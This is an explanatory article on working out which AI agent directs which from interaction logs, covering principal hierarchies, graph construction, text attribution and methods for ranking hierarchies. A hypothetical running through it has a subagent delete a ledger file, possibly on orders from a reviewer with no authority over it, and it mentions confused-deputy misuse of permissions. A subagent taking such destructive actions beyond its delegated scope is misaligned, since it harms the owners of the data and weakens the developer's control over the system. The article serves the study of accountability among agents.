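# Inferring who directs whom among AI agents from their interaction logs

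## Authority, instructions and logs in systems of several AI agents

Some AI systems consist of several agents that divide a job and message each other about it. An agent here is an AI model running with instructions, tools and some freedom to choose its next step. Such a system may keep a full log of who wrote to whom without recording who had the right to instruct whom. Inferring direction from interaction logs means trying to work out who had that right from the logged messages. The idea comes from research on human organisations, where analysts have long tried to reconstruct a company's chain of command from its emails.

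Suppose a developer sets five agents to tidy up a software project: an orchestrator, three subagents (A, B and C) and a reviewer. A file of accounts, ledger.db, disappears, and an investigator has the agents' message log. At 10:02 the orchestrator told A to list the files that no program uses, B to clear out old material and C to run the tests. At 10:09 A returned a list of twelve files, including ledger.db. At 10:11 the reviewer wrote to B that ledger.db looked out of date and should be deleted. At 10:12 the orchestrator forwarded A's list to B and told it to carry on. B deleted the file at 10:14 and reported back to the orchestrator at 10:15, and C reported back at 10:16.

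The log doesn't show whose instruction B followed when it deleted the file. The orchestrator assigned the work, the reviewer named the file, and A first put it on the list, so a case can be made for each of them. The log also doesn't show whether the reviewer had any right to give B orders.

### How an instruction reaches an agent

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent has started or given work. Groth (2026) describes such a setup in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*. In the summer of 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding app, began letting one thread (a running conversation with an agent) start new threads and send messages to existing ones. Groth then set up one orchestrator per project, which creates a thread for each piece of work and coordinates the threads but builds nothing itself. Any thread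 can write to others, whether or not it started them, so a reviewer can write directly to a subagent that another agent set to work.

A language model is active only when an application runs it. For each run, the application gives it a text that typically begins with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application) and continues with the conversation so far. To act on the outside world, the model produces a tool call, which is a message to a program that, for example, deletes files. The application runs the program, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this until the model ends its turn.

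An order from the orchestrator, a suggestion from a peer agent and a sentence on a web page all reach the agent as text in the same input. Developers therefore need a rule for which parts of that text count as instructions.

### Whose instructions should prevail

That rule is the principal hierarchy. An agent's principals are the people, organisations or other agents whose instructions it is meant to act on. The hierarchy ranks them and determines whose instructions prevail and within what limits.

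*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, defines principals as "those whose instructions Claude should give weight to" and on whose behalf it should act. The three types, in rough order of trust, are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on its models) and users. Users have some entitlements that no operator can override, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. Operators can raise a user's permissions, but not above their own. A party's place depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is, so an AI model can be an operator, just as a company can.

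Under the constitution, Claude acts "as an operator and/or user" for each subagent it instructs. The subagents' replies carry no authority over Claude, which should treat each one as a "conversational input", the same category as search results and shared documents. Claude should weigh any instruction inside such an input as information and never treat it as a command. A conversation may also include agents that are not Claude's principals, such as one negotiating for the other side, and Claude need not follow their instructions.

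OpenAI arrives at something similar by labelling messages. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority:

1. Root: fixed rules that come only from the Model Spec itself.
2. System: rules from OpenAI, which it can vary by product or type of user.
3. Developer: instructions from those who build on OpenAI's models.
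4. User: instructions from end users.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.

A category below all five has no authority. It includes the model's own earlier messages, tool outputs, and quoted or untrusted text. The model should ignore instructions in this category unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one supersedes the earlier one.

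OpenAI has since revised the document, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found that the chain of command "remains fundamentally unchanged". One addition that matters for systems of several agents is that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. For example, an orchestrator that may not delete a file has no authority to have a subagent delete it.

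Anthropic's scheme explicitly includes the orchestrator, whereas OpenAI's 2025 definitions list five message roles (system, developer, user, assistant, tool) and reserve none for another agent. Under OpenAI's scheme, the authority of an agent's message therefore depends on how the application passes it on. The orchestrator's text has user-level authority if B receives it as a user message, but no authority by default if B receives it as a tool result. Developers may also send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that no model wrote. A role label in a log is good evidence of how the application presented a message, but it doesn't show whether the application should have presented it that way.

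These texts settle part of the dispute over the missing file. The orchestrator was B's principal, so its messages at 10:02 and 10:12 were instructions. A's list was information for the orchestrator to judge. The reviewer's role is harder to determine. On Anthropic's account, B did not have to obey the reviewer unless someone had given the reviewer a principal's role. But Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to use discernment where roles are ambiguous or clear only from context, and they expect to give more detailed guidance later. An investigator would have to find out what the developer had set up.

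Both hierarchies also describe intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude might not always live up to the document, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat about the new edition, that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An investigator therefore can't determine why B acted as it did from the correct hierarchy alone, because B may have obeyed a reviewer it should have ignored.

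### Authority, influence and communication

Everyday talk about who is "in charge" conflates communication, influence and authority, though each can occur without the other two. Communication is sending a message from one party to another. Influence is the effect that one party's messages, including anything it leaves in a shared file for others to read, have on another's behaviour. Authority is the recognised right to instruct an agent or decide a matter, whether or not anyone uses it.

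A person can have authority over agents without giving them instructions. *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes nine agents that Gölles built to prepare meetings, quotes and other sales work. Each agent is a folder containing a file for its role and rules and another for its permissions. Nothing goes out to a customer without Gölles's approval. Gölles still has this right of approval on days when no agent has prepared anything for a customer, even though it then produces no messages and doesn't affect what any agent does.

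Agents that share a store of data can easily influence one another without having authority over one another. *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026) describes a planning agent and a set of background agents that keep their shared state in a small database file. In such a system, one background agent could mark a task as finished, and another could read the entry and skip the task. The first agent would have changed what the second does without messaging it or having any right to direct it. A person can also pass influence between agents. Before the orchestrators, Groth copied bug reports by hand from a customer-support thread into a coding thread, so the support agent's words shaped the coding agent's work without any messages between the two.

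Communication alone does not show who directs whom. Suppose C copies the reviewer in on hourly test results, but the reviewer has no duty to act on them and would reach the same verdicts without them. A log would still show steady traffic from C to the reviewer.

Economists have a well-known distinction that cuts across this one. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose among projects whose merits neither knows at the outset. Each puts effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project the superior prefers. A superior who has not learned them does better to accept an informed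 subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, because some projects are disastrous and the two parties' interests overlap to a degree. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e.

With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, that comes to 0.72, so the subordinate's choice goes through in nearly three cases out of four, although the superior always keeps the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole also showed that overload shifts real authority to subordinates, because a superior with many subordinates can examine fewer of their proposals.

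Here, "authority" means formal authority in their sense. Real authority is influence that settles a decision. The orchestrator in the example forwarded A's list three minutes after receiving it. If it checked none of the twelve entries, it had formal authority over the choice of files and A had real authority, at least until the reviewer stepped in. An orchestrator that supervises fifty subagents is probably an overloaded superior most of the time, and so is a person who approves the work of a dozen agents between meetings.

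### From message logs to an authority graph

These relations can be drawn as networks, and the log gives direct access to only some of them.

The communication graph has one node per party and an arrow from each sender to each party it messaged, with the number of messages and their times. The example has eight messages. The orchestrator sent two to B and one each to A and C, each of the three subagents sent one back to the orchestrator, and the reviewer sent one to B.

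The execution graph shows which logged event triggered which other event. Suppose B was idle until the orchestrator's 10:12 message triggered a new run of the model, and that run produced the tool call that deleted ledger.db. The graph then traces the deletion back to the orchestrator. But the run's input also included the reviewer's message from 10:11, the only one that singled out the file. The trigger explains why B ran at that moment, but it may not explain why B chose that file.

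The authority graph shows who delegated authority to whom. Delegation is the grant of a task together with the limited authority to carry it out, so each arrow should come with a scope and perhaps an expiry date. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the whole chain, from a human to a planning agent to an executing agent to a tool, as the thing that holds authority. Each link may pass on less than it received and never more. If C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ are the sets of permitted actions along the chain, the last agent may do only what lies in all of them:

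C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

Suppose the developer could delete anything in the project but gave the orchestrator deletion rights only in the build folder, and ledger.db was stored elsewhere. Then no instruction from the orchestrator could have authorised the deletion, even if the log clearly shows that it sent one. If B's software account was still technically able to delete the file, and the reviewer's was not, this may also be a case of what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own permissions at the request of someone with fewer. According to Tallam, existing authorisation systems typically reduce such a chain of requests to its most recent caller. Here that would be B, whose involvement is already undisputed.

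*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, also handles execution and authority with separate mechanisms. A tree of traced events, modelled on the traces engineers use to follow work across distributed computer systems, keeps track of which agent took each action. A separate operation intersects the authorities involved. An investigator whose log contains only messages has to infer what a designer who built in both mechanisms could look up.

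The inference problem is to recover the authority graph from the communication graph, and perhaps the execution graph. This is hard because different authority arrangements can produce the same log. In the eight-message example, the developer may have entitled the reviewer to order corrections from any subagent, or the reviewer may have been allowed only to report to the orchestrator and overstepped. Both possibilities fit the log exactly, and this ambiguity underlies the formal proof that standard telemetry cannot determine delegation. To choose between them, an investigator needs a further assumption about how authority is reflected in message traffic.

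Organisational network analysis is one source of such assumptions. It studies organisations as networks of people linked by their contacts, using surveys, meeting records and above all email. One recurring idea is that differences in rank produce a flow asymmetry, a difference between the traffic from one party to another and the traffic in return. Ranking methods can combine these differences across a whole network into an order from top to bottom. The methods look transferable to AI agents because many of them need only a sender, a recipient and a time for each message, which agent logs commonly record. They don't require anyone to read the messages or trust what an agent wrote about its own role. However, the simplest version, which compares message counts between two agents, does badly on the example log. The orchestrator and the reviewer each sent B one more message than they got back,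 so they look equally senior to B. The orchestrator plainly directed A, but they sent each other the same number of messages.

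## Turning logs into a graph of who contacted whom

The methods that rank senders take an adjacency matrix as input, not a raw log. This is a table with one row and one column per party, in which the entry Wᵢⱼ gives the traffic from party i to party j. *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication among language-model agents, uses the simplest version, in which the entry is 1 if information flows from agent i to agent j and 0 otherwise. To fill in the table, an investigator has to decide what counts as an agent, what counts as a message, how to treat shared files, and how to weight and date the traffic. These decisions can change which agent ranks highest.

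### What counts as one agent

A node could stand for a model, a process, a role, a session or a credential (the account or key that software uses to log in to other systems). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for monitoring data, has separate fields for an agent's ID, name, version, model and conversation. Most of these need to be recorded only where they are available, so an investigator may find a model name and little else. The standard had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

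The model is usually the worst thing to use as a node. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) studied teams of up to sixteen coding agents. Every agent ran on the same model, so a graph with one node per model would have had only one node. Processes are easy to tell apart, but if each process is a node, an agent that crashes and restarts becomes two nodes.

Credentials are convenient to use as nodes because other systems already log them, but one node may then stand for several agents. Agents often share a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose A and B from the missing-file example both used an account called build-bot. The build-bot node would receive the orchestrator's orders to both agents and the reviewer's message to B, and the graph couldn't show which agent deleted the file. Any message from A to B would become an arrow from build-bot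 to itself, so it couldn't show which agent ranks higher.

This kind of sharing is common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that agents most commonly log in with static keys, passwords and shared service accounts. Its report *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), on a survey it ran with the company Aembit, says that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Some organisations let an agent use a person's login, and *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that every downstream log then shows the agent's action as the person's. A graph with one node per credential would therefore merge the human at the top of the hierarchy with an agent at the bottom. An investigator can't reliably tell them apart by their behaviour either. *AI Identity* (2026) rules out behaviour as an identity signal because one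 agent can respond quite differently to the same prompt on two occasions.

When an orchestrator starts many subagent sessions, an investigator has to decide whether to make each session or each role a node. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used *Transect*, a tool for reading long agent transcripts, to examine a run in which one orchestrator deployed subagents 79 times. One node per deployment gives 80 nodes including the orchestrator, many of them probably too short-lived to show any pattern. One node per role gives a handful of nodes with plenty of traffic each, but merges agents that never shared a conversation. Grouping by role can also be circular, because *Transect* can label a subagent's role from the orchestrator's instructions, and an investigator who builds nodes from those labels has already used evidence about delegation to infer delegation.

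What a node should represent depends on the question, since authority usually belongs to a role but a particular instance carries out an action such as deleting a file. It is safest to make each instance a node and record its role, model and credential as attributes, because an analyst can merge nodes later but can't split them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends IDs that distinguish otherwise identical subagents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would add the operator, the person or process that authorised the agent, its tools, and the scope and duration of its permissions.

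Some graphs use turns or actions as nodes instead of agents. The simplest graph in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has one node for each uninterrupted turn by an agent. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) uses actions and their products, such as plans and code patches, so two exchanges between the same pair of agents produce separate nodes. Such graphs are good for tracing how a failure happened, but an analyst must add up the traffic between each pair of agents before ranking the agents.

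### What counts as a message

*Beyond Preset Identities* (2026), a study of ten simulated agents in a café, counted 635 of the 791 chat entries in its log. It excluded one empty entry and 155 that involved the researcher. Each remaining message added one to the total from its sender to its named addressee. This rule suits a study of how agents regroup among themselves. An investigator looking for authority should be slower to discard the fifth of the log that involves a human, because the human may be giving the orders.

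Replies matter most for flow asymmetry. One way to measure it for a pair is

a = (Wᵢⱼ − Wⱼᵢ) / (Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ),

which runs from −1 (all traffic goes from j to i) to 1 (all traffic goes from i to j). Suppose an orchestrator makes k requests of a subagent, the software automatically returns k replies, and the subagent also sends u messages unprompted. If every reply is its own arrow, the orchestrator's asymmetry is −u / (2k + u). If each request and its reply fold into a single arrow in the direction of the request, it is (k − u) / (k + u). With four requests and one unprompted message, the first formula gives −0.11 and the second gives 0.6. On the same traffic, the orchestrator looks slightly junior to its own subagent or clearly senior to it.

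Folding would break the tie between the orchestrator and A in the missing-file example, but the reviewer would still look senior to B. It also treats whoever starts an exchange as the one directing it. If B asks "May I delete this?" and the orchestrator answers "Yes", the folded arrow runs from B to the orchestrator, although the orchestrator made the decision. A reasonable compromise is to fold only software-generated replies and keep those that a model composed, but this works only if the log links each reply to its request.

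The graph also depends on how it represents broadcasts. When Destefanis and Aste's teams grew from eight agents to sixteen on a sixteen-step task, messages to one named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run and broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0. The total number of messages barely changed, but if each broadcast becomes one arrow per recipient, the number of arrows rises from about 121 to about 522 per run. Expanding broadcasts this way makes sense if every agent reads them. Otherwise it is better to give the shared channel its own node, with an arrow in for each post and an arrow out for each agent that opens it.

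A message that the software resends after a timeout is one message, and counting it twice makes an agent with a bad connection look important. Status polls, such as a "Still running?" sent every minute, can outnumber all the other messages in the log. But they show that one party monitors another, so they are worth keeping as a separate type of arrow.

### Shared files and memory

Destefanis and Aste also make files nodes, to capture coordination through shared files. A write is an arrow from agent to file, and a read is an arrow from file to agent. Each arrow has a time, a size in bytes and a count of the tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) used. The same scheme works for a shared memory store. File nodes let the graph show that many agents read what one agent wrote, even hours later.

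Most ranking methods work only on graphs whose nodes are all agents, so the analyst eventually has to remove the file nodes. The usual shortcut is to draw an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B reads a file after A has written to it. If several agents edited the file, the analyst must either credit the most recent writer, which ignores earlier contributions, or credit them all, which may include agents whose text is no longer in the file. The arrows also don't show whether the reader followed the writer's instructions. An orchestrator that reads every subagent's results receives many arrows, which look the same as the arrows drawn when subagents read a plan the orchestrator wrote for them to follow.

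File activity is also easy to miss. Destefanis and Aste's graph includes reads and writes made through the agents' file tools, but if an agent opens the same file with a shell command, the graph shows no arrow. As a result, ten of their runs have no recorded write for the team's finished program.

### Time windows and weights

A single graph of a whole run averages over changes in who leads. Dividing the run into windows, with a graph for each, can show those changes, but each graph then draws on fewer messages. Clock time is not always the best way to divide a run. Pilditch and colleagues number the agents' outputs in order because the time between outputs can vary, and for questions of authority it may be better to start a new window whenever someone assigns a new task. The log also limits how short the windows can be. In the café study, the log records the order of the rounds but not the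 order of messages within a round.

The choice of weight can reverse an arrow's apparent direction. If an orchestrator sends a 40-token order and gets back a 900-token report, the pair is even by message count, but the orchestrator's asymmetry by tokens is −0.91. Counts are the better default for inferring direction, because orders tend to be short. Tokens and bytes are more useful for tracing where the work went. It also matters how the token figures were produced. Destefanis and Aste estimated tokens for messages from their length, but for file operations they divided the output of a whole turn evenly among its tool calls, and they warn against comparing the two.

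Thresholds are a cruder kind of weight. In teams of eight agents, Destefanis and Aste found that drawing an arrow for any message connected almost every agent to every other on one of their tasks. When they required at least two messages from a sender to the same recipient, the average agent had between three and five such recipients out of a possible seven, depending on when they collected the data. A threshold of two removes one-off greetings, but it also removes orders that an agent gave once and didn't need to repeat.

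### One log, two matrices

Suppose the developer asks the same team to restore the missing file, and the log for that afternoon has ten lines.

| Line | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | Orchestrator broadcasts to A, B and C: restore ledger.db; A picks the backup, B restores it, C tests |
| 2 | 14:01 | A to orchestrator: automatic receipt |
| 3 | 14:04 | Orchestrator to B: automatic status poll |
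| 4 | 14:04 | B to orchestrator: automatic status reply |
| 5 | 14:06 | A writes restore-plan.md |
| 6 | 14:07 | B reads restore-plan.md |
| 7 | 14:10 | Orchestrator to C: run the tests |
| 8 | 14:11 | Orchestrator to C: automatic resend of line 7 |
| 9 | 14:15 | C to orchestrator: test results |
| 10 | 14:17 | Reviewer to B: the March copy is the right one |

A literal count includes every line with a sender and a recipient, counts the broadcast as three arrows, and leaves out the file. Rows are senders and columns are recipients, except the last column, which gives messages sent minus messages received.

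| Literal count | Orch. | A | B | C | Reviewer | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orch. | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

A filtered count excludes automatic traffic and includes only messages sent to a named agent, not broadcasts. When one agent reads a file that another wrote, the graph has an arrow from the writer to the reader.

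| Filtered count | Orch. | A | B | C | Reviewer | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orch. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The orchestrator ranks clearly first in the literal count. In the filtered count, which looks more careful, it falls behind A and the reviewer, even though it assigned all the work. Most of that drop comes from excluding the broadcast, the most important instruction in the log. Adding it back returns the orchestrator to +3.

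An investigator who already suspects someone could choose graph-building rules that support that suspicion. The best protection is to write the rules down before computing any ranking, then report whether the ranking holds under other reasonable rules.

### What the log leaves out

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 90 studies on recording and analysing agents' activity. It finds that logging methods commonly capture what happens inside one agent, including its calls to models and tools, their inputs and results, and their timing. They capture the links between agents less consistently, so two agents may both have detailed records with nothing to connect a message in one to an action in the other. Fewer methods record an agent's reasoning or permissions, though some attach delegation identifiers to actions.

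Most of these methods run inside the software that operates the agents. A few intercept traffic from outside, for example at a gateway between agents and their tools. There they can catch activity that the internal log misses, but they have more trouble tying it to a particular agent. Wang and colleagues surveyed published research, so their results show what researchers have built, not what companies keep. They warn that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that nobody recorded at the time, and this applies to both research systems and company logs.

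A missing system prompt is usually the most serious gap in a log used to infer authority. OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts but makes both system instructions and message text opt-in. A developer who follows the defaults could therefore have a complete matrix of traffic between agents but none of the message text. In some of Destefanis and Aste's runs, one agent was the coordinator, but this appeared only in its own prompt. Configuration files, such as the permission files in Gölles's sales system, can matter just as much.

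Human instructions often reach agents through a separate channel. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, a human operator, reachable over the chat app Telegram, sent 57 messages. The transcript included these messages, but a log of traffic between agents would not. Neither record would include a decision that the developer announced in a meeting.

An investigator should ask for the prompts, the configuration and the human chat channels along with the log, and should list whatever is missing next to the graph. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a zero in the matrix means that two parties had no contact or that nobody logged their contact.

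If the message text is available, it may be more useful than the graph. *EAIR* (2026) had an AI auditor examine 100 runs of business agents under three conditions: with a graph that included labels for authority and permissions, with the graph without those labels, and with no graph. The auditor found the planted problems in all three conditions. But it could always read the logs, so we can infer little from this result about what an investigator could learn from traffic alone.

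### Attributing text that has lost its labels

Sometimes even the senders' names are missing, for example because someone pasted several agents' work into one report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose implicit execution tracing, which works only if the developer sets it up in advance. Each agent gets a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities its language model uses to pick each token, leaving a statistical pattern in the text.

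An auditor who holds all the keys can then look for the patterns. For each agent a, the auditor computes how well each token j fits that agent's key, xⱼ(a), and averages over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)].

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. An abrupt change in its lead over the runner-up suggests that another agent has started writing. Windows of 64 tokens worked best, so a short order such as "carry on" would probably be hard to attribute.

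Nian and colleagues tested the method on teams of four, five and six agents, arranged as a star, a chain or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. It assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. The overlap, which is the number of tokens an agent both wrote and got credit for divided by the number it wrote or got credit for, was between 0.81 and 0.84. Two general-purpose language models that saw only the text got less than a third of the tokens right. Older watermarking schemes, adapted to give each agent its own key, did much better, and the new method beat the best of them by roughly two to seven percentage points.

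They then removed the agents' names from records of failed runs and tested how often three existing methods could identify the agent responsible for each failure. The methods were right at most 4% of the time without the hidden patterns and 21% to 25% of the time with them, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were intact.

Even perfect attribution would identify only the senders. Nian and colleagues build a graph from their results, but its arrows show whose text follows whose. If agents A and B in a star network each report only to the orchestrator, but B's paragraph follows A's in the final document, the graph still has an arrow from A to B. The method also assumes that the agents cooperate, and heavy rewriting erodes the patterns it relies on. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

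## Ranking senders and rebuilding a chain of command from message counts

An investigator with a matrix of message counts can try to recover either a ranking or a chain of command. A ranking orders the parties from most senior to most junior. A chain of command links each party to its direct superior, as an organisation chart does. A ranking contains less information. In a company with two managers and six staff, it might correctly place both managers above all six staff without showing who reports to which manager.

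Researchers built most of the methods below for company email, online social networks, sports results or contests between animals. Each method relies on an assumption about how rank affects who contacts whom, and will usually produce an answer even when that assumption is false.

A small office shows how they work. A head, H, directs a manager, M, who directs two staff members, A and B. They exchange 66 emails in one month. Rows are senders and columns are recipients.

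| | H | M | A | B | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| M | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| A | 0 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Received | 10 | 32 | 13 | 11 | 66 |

### Which direction counts as up

People in this office write to their superiors more than their superiors write to them. For example, A sends M 14 emails and gets 8 back. We can therefore treat each email here as weak evidence that the recipient ranks above the sender.

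The opposite assumption is also easy to defend. In *Tiers for peers*, Tatti (2019) gives the example of a line manager in a large, conservative company, who is more likely to email employees than to receive email from them.

The counts alone can't show which assumption is right. Reversing the direction of every message exactly inverts the rankings from net flow, agony and SpringRank (all explained below), but the traffic looks just as hierarchical as before. An investigator has to get the direction from other evidence, ideally a few pairs whose relationship is already known. The choice matters a lot for AI agents. In the literal count of the log about restoring ledger.db, the orchestrator sent three more messages than it received, so a method that treats recipients as senior would rank it last.

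### Net flow and reciprocation

The simplest ranking uses net flow, the number of messages a party receives minus the number it sends:

net(i) = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ.

For the office, this gives:

- H: 10 − 6 = +4
- M: 32 − 24 = +8
- A: 13 − 19 = −6
- B: 11 − 17 = −6

Net flow correctly puts A and B at the bottom, but it wrongly puts M above H. M gains 6 from A and 6 from B, and loses 4 to H. H gains only those 4, because nobody else writes to it. A high net flow can therefore come from having many subordinates who write often rather than from being senior, so a middle manager with a big team will tend to score higher than a chief executive who deals with two deputies.

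Reciprocation avoids some of this by using proportions. Sent reciprocation is the share of a party's outgoing messages that the recipients match with messages of their own, and received reciprocation is the share of incoming messages that the party matches. The assumption is that superiors usually get answers but don't always give them. If the log doesn't link replies to requests, a rough version counts the matched messages for each pair as the smaller of the two totals:

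matched(i) = Σⱼ min(Wᵢⱼ, Wⱼᵢ).

Dividing this by the number sent or received gives the two shares.

| | Matched | Sent reciprocation | Received reciprocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | 6/6 = 100% | 6/10 = 60% |
| M | 20 | 20/24 = 83% | 20/32 = 63% |
| A | 13 | 13/19 = 68% | 13/13 = 100% |
| B | 11 | 11/17 = 65% | 11/11 = 100% |

Sent reciprocation falls from H to M to the staff, and received reciprocation rises, so both measures rank H above M. However, a matched message may not be an answer. Two parties who sent each other five unrelated announcements would have perfect reciprocation. Automatic receipts cause a similar problem among AI agents by pushing everyone's sent reciprocation towards 100%.

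If some people's positions are already known, an investigator can train a classifier (a program that learns categories from labelled examples) instead of choosing a formula. Namata, Getoor and Diehl, in *Inferring Organizational Titles in Online Communication*, did this for 124 employees of Enron, the US energy company whose emails a federal regulator published after its collapse. They used several standard classifiers to predict which of six broad job titles each person held, based on email counts. Some versions used the total number of emails, others separated sent from received, and others counted emails to and from people with each title.

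The total message count worked about as well as separate counts for each direction, so direction may be less useful than the other methods here imply. A job title shows only someone's approximate level, and Namata and colleagues left identifying who reports directly to whom for future work. To use this approach on AI agents, an investigator would need logs from similar teams in which the agents' roles are known. A developer could produce these logs by running the same software with known instructions.

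### Scoring people by activity, contacts and response times

Rowe, Creamer and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Social Hierarchy Detection through Email Network Analysis*, also tested their method on Enron. They combined many assumed signs of importance into one score, without using the text of the emails. People score higher if they handle more email, get faster replies and belong to more and larger groups whose members all write to each other.

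The program first measures volume, the number of emails each person sent and received. It then measures response time. For every email from person x to person y, it finds the next email from y to x and records the delay. It ignores delays of more than three business days, because the later email is probably about something else. The average delay measures how quickly other people answer x, so a short one suggests that x matters to them.

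The program then draws a network without arrows, linking two people if they exchanged at least a chosen number of emails. It looks for cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else and no outsider is linked to every member. A clique of n people adds 2ⁿ⁻¹ to each member's raw clique score, so each member gets 32 points from a clique of six and 4 from a clique of three. A weighted version multiplies this by a score based on response time.

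The remaining measures describe each person's position in the network. They include the number of contacts, the average number of steps to everyone else, and betweenness, which is the share of shortest paths between other people that run through this person. Clustering is the share of a person's contacts who are also in contact with each other. The "hubs-and-authorities" measure, which comes from ranking web pages, gives higher scores to people with links to and from well-connected people.

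To combine measures with different units, the program puts each on a scale from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average:

C(x, i) = 100 × (xᵢ − min x) / (max x − min x)

S(i) = Σₓ wₓC(x, i) / Σₓ wₓ.

Here x is a measure, xᵢ is its value for person i, and wₓ is its weight. As printed, the formula gives 100 to the person who waits longest for replies, so anyone implementing it has to reverse the scale for any measure where a low value suggests importance. Rowe and colleagues then divided the final score into five equal bands, from 80–100 at the top to 0–20 at the bottom.

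The example office has no response times, but the other parts are easy to compute. The office's cliques are {H, M} and {M, A, B}. The last column is the equally weighted average of volume, contacts and raw clique score.

| | Emails sent and received | Contacts | Raw clique score | Average after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| M | 56 | 3 | 6 | 100 |
| A | 32 | 2 | 4 | 47 |
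| B | 28 | 2 | 4 | 43 |

The head of the office comes last on every measure. This example makes the method look a little worse than it is, because a real head would also write to people elsewhere in the company, and fast replies from M could raise H's score. Still, an assistant who arranges everyone's meetings will score well, and so will an AI agent that relays messages between teams, whether or not either can give orders.

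The result also depends on the weights. Rowe and colleagues said that the right weights would vary between organisations, so their software let users change them if the chart looked wrong. This is reasonable for someone exploring an archive, but an investigator who doesn't know the true chart can't tell whether the inferred one is wrong, and so should fix the weights in advance, along with the rules for building the graph.

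*Discovering Organizational Hierarchy through a Corporate Ranking Algorithm* (Creamer, Stolfo and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor called CorpRank, which keeps similar measures but sets their weights by principal component analysis instead of letting the user choose them. This technique finds the weighted combination of measures along which people differ most. That makes the weights harder to manipulate, but they still reflect variation rather than seniority. If people differ most in how much email they handle, the main component will mostly measure email volume.

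### Agony

Agony is the total penalty a ranking incurs for messages that don't go from a lower to a higher rank. Mangesh Gupte and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Hierarchy in Directed Online Social Networks* (2011). The method gives each party a whole-number level r, with higher numbers for superiors. A message from u to v then costs

max(r(u) − r(v) + 1, 0).

The algorithm gives no penalty to a message sent to someone at a higher level. The penalty is 1 for a message between equals, 2 for a message to someone one level below, and 1 more for each further level down. The algorithm looks for the assignment of levels with the lowest total penalty.

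The method has to penalize messages between equals. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, points out that without the +1, putting everyone on the same level would carry no penalty, and the measure would be useless.

Suppose H is at level 2, M at level 1, and A and B at level 0. The upward emails are free, and the others cost:

- H to M: 6 emails × 2 = 12
- M to A: 8 emails × 2 = 16
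- M to B: 6 emails × 2 = 12
- between A and B: 10 emails × 1 = 10

The total is 50. Putting everyone on one level gives a total of 66, because all 66 emails then go between equals. Putting H and M together above A and B gives 54, and putting M alone at the top with the other three below gives 58.

No ranking can cost less than 50. In any closed loop of messages, such as one from H to M and one back, the differences in level cancel out and leave only the +1 for each message, so a loop of k messages costs at least k under any ranking. In this office, 50 emails form such loops: 6 each way between H and M, 8 each way between M and A, 6 each way between M and B, and 5 each way between A and B. The levels 2, 1, 0, 0 cost exactly 50, so they achieve the minimum.

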